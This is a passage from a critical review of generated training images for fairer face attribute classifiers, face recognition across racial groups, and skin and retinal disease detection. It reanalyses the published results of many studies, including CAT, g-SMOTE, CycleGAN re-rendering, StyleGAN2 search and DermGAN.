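Ramaswamy and colleagues report an overall error of 20% for the same label when they trained on generated pairs alone. Their figures for men cannot all be right, because the total error (18%) is lower than both the false positive rate (39%) and the false negative rate (27%).

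### Labels from a few hand-picked images

Errors in the classifier that labels the generated images can spread to the new training set. Li and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *CAT*, avoid this by having people label a small set of generated faces, with and without the attribute. They compare the faces' latent vectors one coordinate at a time and select the coordinates on which all the faces with the attribute have similar values, as well as those on which these faces differ clearly from all the faces without it. Copying the selected values into a new random vector should give a new face with the attribute, so its label is known from the start.

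The similarity test is loose because two random coordinates differ by less than the threshold about 95% of the time. With only a few examples, many irrelevant coordinates will pass. Copying too many of them makes every face look alike, as Li and Abd-Almageed observed when they pushed the thresholds too far.

For nine attributes that remained biased even after they had equalised the numbers of men and women, they report these averages:

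| Training set | Average precision | DEO |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women | 74.7 | 23.4 |
| Resampled real photographs | 68.8 | 9.4 |
| Latent-space pairs | 72.6 | 19.3 |
| CAT | 72.6 | 8.4 |

CAT reduced DEO far more than latent-space pairs did, with the same average precision. Resampling real photographs achieved almost as low a DEO, so the generated images mainly added 3.8 points of average precision. The biggest improvements were for noses and double chins. Ramaswamy and colleagues had judged the "big nose" labels inconsistent and the "pointy nose" labels dependent on gender, so it is unclear what a fair classifier of either would be. Average precision was still 2.1 points below the starting level, and the averages do not show which group the loss affected.

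### Lower DEO, worse results for the worst-served group

Zietlow and colleagues looked for exactly this kind of loss when they tested published fairness methods on CelebA. They used 13 of the attributes with gender-independent labels and measured accuracy separately for men and women. Five of the results were:

| Training method | Better group | Worse group | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.46 | 90.14 | 12.5 |
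| Penalty on DEO | 94.42 | 87.86 | 3.8 |
| Latent-space pairs | 94.03 | 89.85 | 9.1 |
| g-SMOTE for everyone | 94.59 | 90.35 | 15.1 |
| g-SMOTE for the weakest group | 94.44 | 90.36 | 14.3 |

Ranking the methods by DEO almost exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy on the worse group. Latent-space pairs lowered DEO by 3.4 points but made the classifier slightly less accurate for both genders. Domain-independent training and reweighting also lowered the worse group's accuracy when Zietlow and colleagues compared them with their own baseline.

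Their explanation uses the split of error into bias, variance and noise. A deep network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its errors on them are near zero for every group and a rule that equalises those errors has almost nothing to act on. The gap on new photographs is then mostly a difference in variance:

$$\text{gap}\approx|V_A-V_B|$$

This gap narrows without harm only when the network generalises better to the weaker group. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that unsuitable generated images may instead improve DEO by making the network worse for everyone. Even a method that works as intended can level down. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that if a developer demands equal results and otherwise maximises accuracy, the best available solution often worsens results for the group that is doing well.

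Fairness penalties in the training loss carry another risk. Hänel, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors*, added fairness terms to the loss and report fairer classifiers for faces and skin lesions. They also show that pulling every predicted probability towards 0.5 can make one of these terms arbitrarily small without changing any yes-or-no decision. The ordinary classification loss counteracts this, so the outcome depends on how the developer weights the two losses.

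### Generating variety instead of equal numbers

The two exceptions in the table above use g-SMOTE, Zietlow and colleagues' own method of generating images. It starts with a GAN that can also convert a real photograph into a latent vector. For each photograph, it finds others nearby in latent space with the same target label, picks a few at random, and generates a new face from a random point between them. The new face gets the shared label, on the assumption that any point between faces with eyeglasses also produces a face with eyeglasses.

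In the adaptive version, the researchers check after each training step which group has the worst results on held-out photographs, and generate more images of that group. With men and women as the groups, this made practically no difference compared with generating images for everyone, so the benefit came from more varied training images rather than from balancing the groups.

The benefit was also small, about 0.2 points for the worse group. In a separate test with 10,000 training photographs, accuracy for the worse group rose on 28 of 32 attributes, which is unlikely to be pure luck. But RandAugment, a standard set of random image distortions that needs little computation, helped more than g-SMOTE. Accuracy for the worse group was 89.15% with no augmentation, 89.63% with g-SMOTE alone, 90.17% with RandAugment alone and 90.33% with both.

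Larger gains appeared when the researchers defined four groups by gender and target label together, such as men who are smiling and men who are not. With the full training set, averages over 32 attributes were:

| Training method | Worst group | All images | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.7 | 87.4 | 22.0 |
| g-SMOTE for everyone | 61.8 | 87.3 | 21.9 |
| g-SMOTE for the weakest group | 68.1 | 85.8 | 12.3 |

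Here the adaptive version raised the worst group's accuracy by 6.3 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6, so accuracy fell for at least one other group. Applying g-SMOTE to every group had no effect, so the choice of group must have mattered. The comparison does not include adaptive sampling of real photographs, which might have produced much of the gain without a GAN.

### Traces of the generator as a shortcut

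Generated images can also create a new shortcut. Take again the training set in which 4,500 of 5,000 women are smiling but only 500 of 5,000 men. Suppose that a developer adds an opposite-gender copy of every photograph, as in the contrastive method:

| Images | Smiling | Not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Real women | 4,500 | 500 |
| Generated women | 500 | 4,500 |
| Real men | 500 | 4,500 |
| Generated men | 4,500 | 500 |

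Each gender now has 5,000 smiling and 5,000 unsmiling images, so gender alone no longer predicts the label. But generators leave faint traces in their images, and a network can predict the label by combining these traces with gender. If it labels real women and generated men as smiling and everyone else as not smiling, it is right 90% of the time without using the mouth. When the network is deployed, every photograph is real, so it would again label women as smiling and men as not smiling.

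Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that no choice of generated images removes this problem as long as they are mixed with the biased photographs and the two kinds are distinguishable. Adding generated images does not change the real ones, so the group still predicts the label among the real images. Latent-space pairs are balanced among themselves, but a network trained on both kinds can still rely on the mouth in generated images and on gender in real ones.

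Qraitem and colleagues trained a network to identify the type of dog or bird in photographs where the background was a misleading cue. They added a balanced set of generated images to these biased photographs. As expected, accuracy on the worst combination of animal and background was higher for generated test images (80.7%) than for real ones (48.9%). Differences in image quality could explain part of this gap, but the network's internal features also separated real from generated images into two clusters.

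These tests used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, rather than a GAN. The proof applies to both kinds of generator, but the size of the effect could differ because Stable Diffusion's output may be easier or harder to recognise than a GAN's.

### Training on generated images first

Qraitem and colleagues' remedy is to keep the two kinds of image apart. They train a network on balanced generated images, then continue training it on the real photographs. Since each stage contains only one kind of image, recognising the generator's traces does not help the network predict the label. The order matters. On the animal photographs, accuracy for the worst combination was:

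| Training | Worst combination, real images |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 |
| Generated images only | 51.2 |
| Real, then generated | 59.6 |
| Generated, then real | 72.6 |

One experiment used CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, to train smile classifiers on sets in which between 90% and 99.9% of each class came from one gender. Accuracy for the worst combination of gender and smile averaged 58.9% without generated images and 82.3% with pretraining on balanced generated images. Average accuracy over the four combinations also rose, from 81.2% to 88.6%, so this was not levelling down. When the pretraining images had the same imbalance as the real ones, the worst combination reached 69.6%, so just under half of its improvement came from pretraining on additional images and the rest from their balance.

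Much of it may also depend on outside information. Stable Diffusion had already learned from a vast collection of captioned images, so it could generate smiling men no matter how few the training set contained. A GAN trained only on the biased photographs lacks that information and would probably produce poorer images of the missing combinations. Qraitem and colleagues warn that even Stable Diffusion sometimes fails to follow a prompt, which could leave the generated set less balanced than intended.

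The second stage can also reteach the network the old shortcut, because the real photographs are still biased. Combining it with an existing fairness method, such as resampling, added about 3 points for the worst combination. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) goes further by freezing all but the network's last layer during the second stage, so the biased photographs cannot alter the features learned from generated images. The last layer could still use signs of gender if those features contain them.

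*AIM-Fair* (2025) uses the opposite order, starting with a network trained on real photographs and then retraining selected layers on balanced generated images. For smile classifiers on CelebA, this gave better accuracy and fairness than retraining every layer, which lets the network adapt too closely to the look of generated images. Qraitem and colleagues had found that this order worked less well when they retrained the whole network, so the best order probably depends on which layers the developer retrains.

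## GAN images for fairer face recognition

Generated images are harder to use in face recognition than in attribute classification, because recognition labels each image with a person's identity. If a generator turns a smiling woman into a smiling man, the label "smiling" is still right, even if he looks nothing like her. For recognition, all the images under one name must look like the same person. Putting two different faces under one name does the same harm as mislabelling web photographs, and putting one face under two names trains the model to separate images that should match.

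Identity is also hard to separate from race. Skin colour and eye shape help tell individuals apart, but annotators and classifiers also use them to assign a racial category. An edit that changes the category can therefore remove part of what makes the person recognisable.

There are two main ways to generate the images. *Synthetic Data in Human Analysis* (Joshi, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) calls altered photographs of real people semi-synthetic and images of invented people fully synthetic. Altering a photograph may distort the person's identity. To make fully synthetic images, the generator must invent thousands of distinct people and keep each one consistent across images.

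### Re-rendering people in other racial categories

Yucer, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation*, generated images of each person in a training set as a member of the other racial categories. They used CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of photographs without needing the same person in both. RFW's four categories form six pairs, so the team trained six CycleGANs, each translating in both directions.

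For African and Caucasian faces, one generator, $G$, turns an African face $a$ into a Caucasian one, and another, $F$, turns a Caucasian face $c$ into an African one. Two discriminators compare the results with real photographs from the target category. They would accept any realistic face, whoever it showed, so the training objective also includes a cycle-consistency loss:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_a\lVert F(G(a))-a\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G(F(c))-c\rVert_1$$

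Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The loss is low when a face translated into the other category and back closely matches the original, so it discourages the generators from discarding information about the person. But it does not guarantee that the translated face looks like the same person. If $G$ replaced every face with a stranger's and $F$ exactly reversed each replacement, the loss would be zero.

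The researchers then added three re-rendered versions of each photograph to the training set, labeled with the original person's name. In an ordinary training set, a network can separate an Asian person from most other people by features that Asian faces share. When everyone appears in all four categories, those features no longer distinguish anybody, and only the features that re-rendering preserves reduce the loss.

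### How much of the improvement was levelling down

Yucer and colleagues first trained on a balanced subset of VGGFace2, with 300 people from each category, and then on the full dataset of 8,631 people. With ArcFace's loss, the accuracies on RFW were:

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced subset | 80.91 | 81.78 | 86.86 | 83.70 | 2.64 |
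| With re-rendered faces | 81.28 | 82.83 | 85.95 | 84.72 | 2.06 |
| Full VGGFace2 | 89.45 | 87.61 | 94.71 | 91.21 | 2.91 |
| With re-rendered faces | 90.10 | 87.73 | 93.72 | 90.50 | 2.45 |

(These standard deviations divide by three, not four. The accuracies in the third row give 3.02 rather than the published 2.91.)

On the balanced subset, accuracy rose for three groups and fell by 0.91 points for Caucasian faces. If Caucasian accuracy had stayed the same, the standard deviation would have fallen only to 2.41, so about 60% of the reduction came from that drop.

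The result on the full dataset, where the researchers re-rendered only the non-Caucasian faces, is weaker. Mean accuracy fell slightly. The gap between groups narrowed mostly because accuracy fell for Caucasian and Indian faces. Accuracy for Asian faces, the group with the lowest accuracy, rose by 0.12 points, which is well within RFW's sampling error.

Two other losses gave the opposite pattern on the balanced subset. Accuracy rose in every category, by 1.0 to 2.0 points with plain softmax and by about half a point with CosFace, a margin loss similar to ArcFace's, but the standard deviation hardly changed with either. These gains may simply come from having four times as many images. Yucer and colleagues did not compare re-rendering with ordinary changes of colour and brightness, which take far less computation and have matched or beaten generated images in tests on other tasks.

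The researchers tested how strong the re-rendering should be. A race classifier assigned only 49% of the re-rendered faces to the intended category. Training the CycleGANs for longer and on more images raised this share but made the recognition network less accurate. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to CycleGAN changing skin colour, hair and eyes first, and then the features that identify the person.

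### Changing age, gender and skin tone together

In *Mitigating Demographic Bias in Facial Datasets with Style-Based Multi-attribute Transfer* (2021), Georgopoulos, Oldfield and colleagues built a GAN that changes several attributes at once. It copies the style of a chosen target photograph instead of following a label such as "over 60", so one face can age in many ways. This variety would be useful for face recognition, but they tested the method on gender classification, where it doesn't matter whether the edited face still looks like the same person.

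A gender classifier correctly labelled only 64% of faces of males under 18 in the KANFace dataset. Adding re-rendered faces to the training set raised this to 77%. But accuracy for females fell by 2 to 4 percentage points in four of the five age groups, so part of the gain may have come from the classifier labelling more faces as male.

Georgopoulos and colleagues trained the GAN on a separate set of celebrity photographs, and they also tried adding those photographs directly to the classifier's training set. This left the gap between boys and older males at 30 to 36 points, while the re-rendered faces cut it to between 19 and 22. The celebrity set contained too few children to fill the shortage, but the GAN could make young faces out of adult ones. However, when the researchers trained the GAN on less than a quarter of the images, a gender classifier trained with its faces was more biased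 than one trained without generated faces.

### Searching a biased generator

Re-rendering adds no new people, which scarce groups usually lack. In *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2*, Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023) looked for new people from these groups in a generator that rarely produces them. (This is a different Jain from the one who studied GANs trained on engineering professors.) They used a StyleGAN2 already trained on FFHQ photographs and did not retrain it. A race classifier labeled more than 6,500 of its 10,000 random images as Caucasian, 171 as African and 26 as Indian.

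The simplest way to collect Black faces from such a generator is rejection sampling, which means generating images at random and keeping only those the classifier labels Black. If 1.71% qualify, collecting 1,000 Black faces means generating about 58,500 images. At just under 0.9 seconds per image, this took 844 minutes, or about 14 hours.

Jain and colleagues instead searched near faces they had already found:

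1. Generate random images until the classifier assigns one to the target group. Put its latent vector, $v_s$, in a queue.
2. Take the next vector from the queue and generate its face. If the classifier assigns the face to another group, discard it.
3. Otherwise, save the vector and make several mutated copies of it, adding a random number between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to each coordinate.
4. Add to the queue those copies that are further from $v_s$ than the vector they came from, and return to step 2.

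Neighbouring latent vectors produce similar faces, so most mutations of a Black face also look Black. The distance rule moves the search towards faces it has not yet produced. In one version of the search, the faces started to look alike after about 500 steps from the same starting point, so the researchers limited the number of steps and restarted from a different point.

The search produced 1,000 Black faces in 17 minutes, about 49 times as fast as rejection sampling (the paper claims more than 200 times). For Indian faces, it took 31 minutes, compared with 752 for rejection sampling. The 752-minute figure does not fit the random sample, because if only 26 images in 10,000 qualified, rejection sampling at the same speed would have taken more than 80 hours.

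Jain and colleagues made several images of each invented person by moving the latent vector along directions that change pose, expression or lighting. They searched both of StyleGAN2's latent spaces and made a smaller and a larger dataset from each. Each larger dataset has 50,000 people in each of six racial groups and 45 images per person, for a total of 13.5 million images. In *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* (2023), the same three researchers construct a less biased generator from an existing one.

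### Recognition after pretraining on generated faces

Generated faces are more uniform in quality than real photographs, so Jain and colleagues used them only for pretraining, then continued training on real images. They tested ArcFace and two later margin losses, ElasticFace and AdaFace. With VGGFace2 as the real data, pretraining on one of the larger generated sets gave these accuracies on RFW:

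| Loss | Pretraining | African | Asian | Indian | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | None | 73.80 | 74.90 | 79.17 | 82.48 | 8.68 |
| ArcFace | Generated faces | 76.47 | 77.10 | 80.58 | 83.12 | 6.65 |
| ElasticFace | None | 70.92 | 71.32 | 74.97 | 77.78 | 6.86 |
| ElasticFace | Generated faces | 76.32 | 76.88 | 80.92 | 83.83 | 7.51 |
| AdaFace | None | 70.18 | 75.67 | 77.97 | 82.52 | 12.34 |
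| AdaFace | Generated faces | 68.40 | 76.07 | 77.20 | 82.02 | 13.62 |

ArcFace's accuracy rose for every group, and most for the group where it had been lowest. ElasticFace also clearly improved, gaining more than 5 points for all four groups, though its gap widened because White faces gained slightly more than the others. AdaFace's accuracy fell for African faces and its gap widened, but the other three generated sets narrowed that gap to between 9.6 and 10.7 points.

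Three losses, three real datasets and four generated ones make 36 comparisons with training on real images alone. Counting from the published accuracies, pretraining on generated faces had these effects:

| Real training set | Gap narrowed | Worst group's accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| BUPT-Balancedface | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| BUPT-Globalface | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

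The accuracy gap between groups narrowed in 15 of the 36 comparisons, although the researchers' engineering school, NYU Tandon, announced that the method had "significantly reduced demographic bias". For ArcFace with BUPT-Globalface, the gap widened with all four generated sets, from 3.0 points to between 3.4 and 4.8. Many of the changes on the two BUPT datasets are small enough to be noise. For ArcFace with BUPT-Balancedface, no group's accuracy rose by more than 0.83 points or fell by more than 0.54.

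Even the gains on VGGFace2 are hard to interpret, because the networks trained on real images alone performed unusually poorly. Yucer and colleagues' ArcFace network, trained on the same dataset, scored between 87.6% and 94.7% on the four RFW categories. Their network trained on just 1,200 people also did better than Jain and colleagues' network without pretraining. On LFW, an easy test with celebrity photographs, Yucer and colleagues' network trained on all of VGGFace2 scored 99.51%, while Jain and colleagues' scored 81.95%. Yucer and colleagues' network had more layers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If something went wrong with the training or the preparation of the images, pretraining may mainly have made up for it.

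The experiments also lack a comparison with unbalanced generated faces. Pretraining on 13.5 million StyleGAN2 images with the generator's usual mix of groups might have produced much of the gain, as unbalanced images did for Qraitem and colleagues' smile classifiers.

Jain, Dholakia and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Zero-Shot Demographically Unbiased Image Generation From an Existing Biased StyleGAN*. When they pretrained ArcFace on only the four groups that RFW tests, then trained it on BUPT-Balancedface, accuracy rose by 0.48 to 1.64 points depending on the group. They also tried the generated faces for gender and ethnicity classification on FairFace and another dataset, where the gains were small. They attribute this to the real data already being balanced.

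### Are the invented people distinct?

The generator learned about some groups from very few people. According to Jain and colleagues, the search produced nearly 50 times as many African and Indian identities as FFHQ contains, which implies that FFHQ has only about 1,000 real people in each group. The search can recombine features the generator learned from these people but cannot add new ones. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the generated faces from minority groups probably vary less than the others.

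The search does not check whether a new face belongs to a new person. The researchers later compared the invented people using a recognition network called SFace and found that very few pairs were similar enough to count as a match. But 50,000 people form 1.25 billion pairs, so even a tiny share can be a large number. If 1 pair in 100,000 were too similar, there would be 12,500 near-duplicate pairs, each with two different names.

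Rahimi, Ecabert and Marcel (2023), in *Toward responsible face datasets*, tested a different way of choosing the group of generated faces. They converted labelled photographs into latent vectors, used a second network to separate the vectors by group, and sampled new vectors from a statistical model of each group. The generated people were more similar to one another than the real people in the original dataset. The method also produced only one image of each person, so it would need an editing step before it could supply training data for recognition. The researchers left Asian faces out of their test of racial categories because their dataset had too few to learn from.

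### Fine-tuning an existing network

A developer with a biased network may not want to retrain it from scratch. Melzi, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data for the Mitigation of Demographic Biases in Face Recognition*, continued training two small networks on generated faces at a very low learning rate. The networks had been trained on CASIA-WebFace, one with ArcFace's loss and one with CosFace's. Before this additional training, both had their highest false match rates on Asian faces, which are scarce in that dataset.

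Their images came from GANDiffFace, which combines two kinds of generator. A GAN invents a person of a chosen ethnicity, gender and age, and a diffusion model adapted to that person then makes more varied pictures, including some with masks, hats or sunglasses. One training set had 200 Asian people, and the other had 300 people, a mix of Asian, Black and White. The table gives results on DiveFace, with the threshold reset after each round of training so that 1% of all different-person pairs match:

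| Network and added faces | False matches, Asian women (%) | Black women (%) | Caucasian women (%) | False non-matches, everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, none | 2.43 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 2.98 |
| ArcFace, Asian only | 0.07 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 7.60 |
| ArcFace, mixed | 1.30 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 3.62 |
| CosFace, none | 3.55 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 5.33 |
| CosFace, Asian only | 3.02 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 4.87 |
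| CosFace, mixed | 3.98 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 5.97 |

For ArcFace, adding only Asian faces reversed the bias. Asian women's false match rate fell well below those of Black and Caucasian women, but the network rejected 13.3% of same-person pairs of Asian women, up from 1.9%. The mixed faces brought the groups' false match rates much closer together. For CosFace, the Asian faces helped a little and the mixed faces made the inequality slightly worse, so a developer could not have used one network's results to predict which set would suit the other.

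Because the overall false match rate stays at 1%, a lower rate for one group means a higher rate for another, and any overall loss of accuracy appears in the false non-match rate (last column). The mixed faces gave the best result, making ArcFace fairer but somewhat less accurate. Its false non-match rate rose from 2.98% to 3.62% on DiveFace and from 61% to 69% on the harder RFW pairs. Among DiveFace's six groups, the rate fell only for Caucasian men.

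### Networks trained only on generated faces

Some developers want to replace real photographs altogether, mainly for privacy. Huber, Luu and colleagues, in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, tested three published networks that had learned only from GAN images. None of the generated training sets was balanced, and each was between 69% and 81% White according to a classifier. The generators had roughly reproduced the proportions of their own training photographs. The results on RFW, compared with a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, were:

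| Network | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap | Ratio of highest to lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 85.52 | 84.27 | 92.52 | 88.03 | 8.25 | 2.10 |
| SFace | 80.17 | 80.93 | 90.15 | 84.32 | 9.98 | 2.01 |
| SynFace | 59.75 | 67.20 | 70.05 | 66.00 | 10.30 | 1.34 |
| USynthFace | 60.25 | 67.67 | 72.40 | 69.13 | 12.15 | 1.44 |

All three networks had larger gaps than the one trained on real photographs, and lower accuracy in every category. Their error ratios were lower, but only because errors were common for every group. SynFace was right on 60% of pairs of African faces, compared with 50% for guessing. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, SynFace and USynthFace also had a lower standard deviation across groups than the network trained on real photographs, but their accuracy was again much lower.

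Huber and colleagues also checked whether each invented person kept the same apparent ethnicity across images. For each person, they took the share of images that a classifier assigned to that person's most common category, then averaged these shares. The average was 92% for real people in CASIA-WebFace, 91% for SFace's training set and 73% for SynFace's, whose method blends pairs of identities. They suggest that this inconsistency might reduce bias, since it makes ethnicity a less reliable guide to identity. Yucer and colleagues deliberately re-rendered people with the same aim. But Huber and colleagues' evidence comes from only three networks that differ in many other ways, and the least consistent training set produced the least accurate network.

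### Is a re-rendered face still the same person?

No photograph could show whether a re-rendered face still looks like the same person, because nobody can be photographed with a different ancestry. A recognition network could compare the original with the re-rendered face, but it may reject a good re-rendering if it relies on skin colour, or accept a bad one if it has trouble telling people in the new category apart.

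Another option is to have people check the generated images. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang and Balakrishnan (2023) changed one attribute of a generated face at a time and had people judge how similar the identities looked. They used these faces to test recognition systems, but developers could screen training images the same way. Checking millions of images would be expensive, and people's judgements of identity may also depend on race.

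A training image can be imperfect and still be useful, however. Mirrored photographs are useful although nobody's face is exactly symmetrical, and re-rendered faces could be useful if they keep enough of the features by which a network recognises real people. The practical test is accuracy on real photographs of the group the network recognises least well. By that standard, Yucer and colleagues' method helped a little with 1,200 people in the training set and made almost no difference with 8,631.

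### Reliance on race classifiers

Both methods also depend on software that assigns people to races. Yucer and colleagues used a classifier to sort the people in VGGFace2 into categories and checked the least certain cases by hand. Jain and colleagues used a classifier to select every face they saved, so their "African" faces are those that one program labeled African. Maluleke and colleagues' annotators had judged 4% of the faces from another generator trained on FFHQ to be Black, more than twice the share that Jain and colleagues' classifier found. Different generator settings may explain the gap, but the classifier could also be missing many Black faces. If so, the search would skip those faces and collect the ones that best fit the classifier's criteria for the group.

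Jain and colleagues argue that wrong labels should have little effect, because the search stops in any direction where the classifier no longer detects the target group. This works for isolated mistakes, but if the classifier is consistently wrong about a whole region of latent space, the search will keep going there and save every face.

Errors are more likely when a developer searches for a combination of traits, such as Black women over 60, because the race, gender and age classifiers all have to be right. The generator may also be unable to produce the combination. Most of the Middle Eastern faces that Jain and colleagues found were male, and the researchers could not tell whether the classifier had failed to recognise Middle Eastern women or StyleGAN2 had hardly learned to generate them.

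## Synthetic medical images for underrepresented patients

Medicine is a useful second area for testing generated training images because doctors can check a diagnosis. For example, a biopsy can show whether a photographed mole is cancerous. Researchers can therefore train a network on generated images and count its errors on images of real patients with confirmed diagnoses.

Some combinations of group and disease are almost absent from medical archives. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (Shabu, Ansari and Aslam, 2026) used 17,728 images from ISIC, an international archive of skin lesion images. Over 70% of them show light skin and fewer than 8% show dark skin. If a tumour appeared in 1% of images for every skin tone, the set would contain about 14 images of it on dark skin. *The Ethical and Societal Considerations for the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*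 reports that about 96% of the participants in AREDS, a clinical trial on eye disease whose images many later studies used, were Caucasian.

### Retinal disease in darker-skinned patients

In *Addressing AI Bias in Retinal Disease Diagnostics* (2020), Burlina, Joshi and colleagues deliberately left diseased retinas of darker-skinned people out of a training set. They trained a network on retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) severe enough to refer to a doctor. The training set had 10,660 diseased retinas from lighter-skinned people and 5,330 healthy retinas from each of the two groups. Because every retina from a darker-skinned person was healthy, the network could learn to treat a dark retina as a sign of health.

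The researchers trained a StyleGAN on the same photographs and used it to supply the missing images in two ways. The first starts with a generated image of a diseased retina and changes its latent vector $w$ in small steps:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\,\nabla_w\,(1-y(w_k))^2$$

Here $y(w)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the retina belongs to a darker-skinned person, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The steps are meant to leave the blood vessels and signs of disease unchanged, but the loss has no term for either. The second way starts with generated retinas that already look like those of darker-skinned people and adds the disease.

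The test used 400 real photographs, 100 for each combination of group and diagnosis. All figures are percentages:

| Training images | Accuracy, lighter skin | Accuracy, darker skin | Disease detected, darker skin | Healthy recognised, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 73.0 | 60.5 | 35 | 86 |
| With darkened diseased retinas | 78.5 | 71.0 | 56 | 86 |
| With disease added to dark retinas | 72.0 | 71.5 | 58 | 85 |

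Both methods clearly helped the worse-served group, so neither was levelling down. The second method has the smaller gap, at 0.5 points compared with 7.5, but that is a poor reason to prefer it, because it classified only one more darker-skin image correctly than the first method and 13 fewer lighter-skin images.

Burlina and colleagues tested the networks on another 6,291 photographs of diseased retinas from darker-skinned people. The share of cases detected rose from 38.5% to 52.6% with the first method and to 49.8% with the second. This gain was smaller than in the main test, and the improved networks still missed about half the cases.

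The group labels are rough because the public dataset did not record ethnicity. This is typical of public retinal datasets, fewer than 20% of which include details such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*. One clinician judged skin tone from the retina alone in 1,555 photographs, using its pigmentation, the width of its vessels and the shape of the optic disc, and a classifier then extended these labels to the rest. The 6,291 photographs in the "darker-skinned" group make up 7% of the dataset, but African Americans with referable disease are about 1.3% of the people in it, so the group must include many others.

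The generator mostly changed pigmentation and barely altered the vessels or the optic disc. That was enough here, but Burlina and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when a disease looks different across populations.

Repeating real cases in the training set is simpler than generating images and may also give much of the benefit. *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* (2025) added synthetic retinal images representing people who later developed eye disease, which improved predictions on internal tests. The resulting networks also did better than networks trained with repeated real cases, but that difference was not statistically significant.

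### GAN images of skin conditions

*DermGAN* (Ghorbani, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) uses an image-to-image GAN to generate pictures of skin conditions from a simple map. The map's background colour encodes one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and a rectangle marks the condition's position and type. Changing the background colour produced the same condition on lighter or darker skin, and moles darkened along with the skin around them.

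The researchers then added 20,000 generated images of eight scarce conditions to 49,920 real photographs. Overall accuracy across 27 categories was 49.6% before the addition and did not change measurably. For melanoma, which had fewer than 200 real examples, the F1 score rose from 0.148 to 0.282, but the 95% intervals (0.067 to 0.193 and 0.110 to 0.356) overlap. The F1 score for ordinary moles fell by 0.113. Ghorbani and colleagues do not report accuracy by skin tone, so this experiment cannot establish whether darker-skinned patients benefited.

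Other skin studies have had mixed results. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh review several in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026). In a 2018 study by Bissoto and colleagues, only one of eight mixtures of real and generated images beat real images alone. The same group compared four GANs in 2021 and found gains on test images from other sources but none on standard tests. Kumarasinghe and colleagues generated 275,472 images with a diffusion model and developed a way to select the most useful ones. One type of classifier did slightly better with their selection method than with the usual one, but a second type did not.

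In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), adding melanoma images generated by StyleGAN2 to the training data raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.925 to 0.945. The real images came from ISIC, where dark skin is rare, so this is weak evidence of a benefit for darker-skinned patients.

### Darker skin on a lesion learned from light skin

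A generator trained on few images of lesions on dark skin has to combine dark skin with lesions it learned from light skin. The result can look convincing but be medically wrong. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, point out that inflammation, which looks red on light skin, often looks purple, brown or grey on dark skin. If a generator puts red rashes on brown skin, a classifier trained on those images learns to rely on a sign that many real patients do not have.

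The generator may also alter a lesion's border or colours while darkening the skin. Those features help distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole, so the image may no longer match its label. Attia and Mukherjee warn that no automatic check would catch this.

A dataset by Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, shows how crude the darkening can be. Kabir trained a GAN on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 lesion images that mostly show light skin, and generated 5,000 "dark" images. The last step blended each image $x$ with a fixed brown tint $t$:

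$$x'=0.2\,x+0.8\,t$$

The tint covers the lesion as well as the skin and shrinks every difference in the image to a fifth of its original size. If the lesion has a brightness of 0.3 and the surrounding skin 0.7, the difference falls from 0.4 to 0.08. Real dark skin does not fade a lesion's internal structure uniformly like this.

The diagnoses attached to these images may also be arbitrary. Kabir lists noise and skin tone as the generator's inputs and describes assigning diagnoses to the finished images in the same proportions as in HAM10000, though elsewhere the paper states that generation also depended on the diagnosis. Adding the images raised a classifier's accuracy from 17.7% to 24.9%, but about 67% of HAM10000 images show ordinary moles, so always answering "mole" would be about 67% accurate on a test set with those proportions. Kabir did not test the classifier on dark-skinned patients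 and acknowledges that real lesions on darker skin may look different.

Attia and Mukherjee turn images of light skin into images of darker skin by copying the lesion unchanged and repainting only the skin around it. This preserves the lesion's shape, but also the colours it had on light skin. On 100 real images of darker skin, their classifier trained with repainted images was right 66 times, compared with 64 for one trained without them. On the 63 images most similar to the training data, it was right one time fewer than the other classifier.

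### Tests on real patients with darker skin

Several recent papers report high accuracy without measuring it on the patients they aim to help. Shabu and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion using 1,407 images of dark skin and generated 808 more. Their classifier reached an accuracy of 92.14%, but the test set included generated images, and they did not report accuracy by skin tone. The classifier also grouped all lesions that arise from pigment cells together, which put melanoma in the same class as harmless moles.

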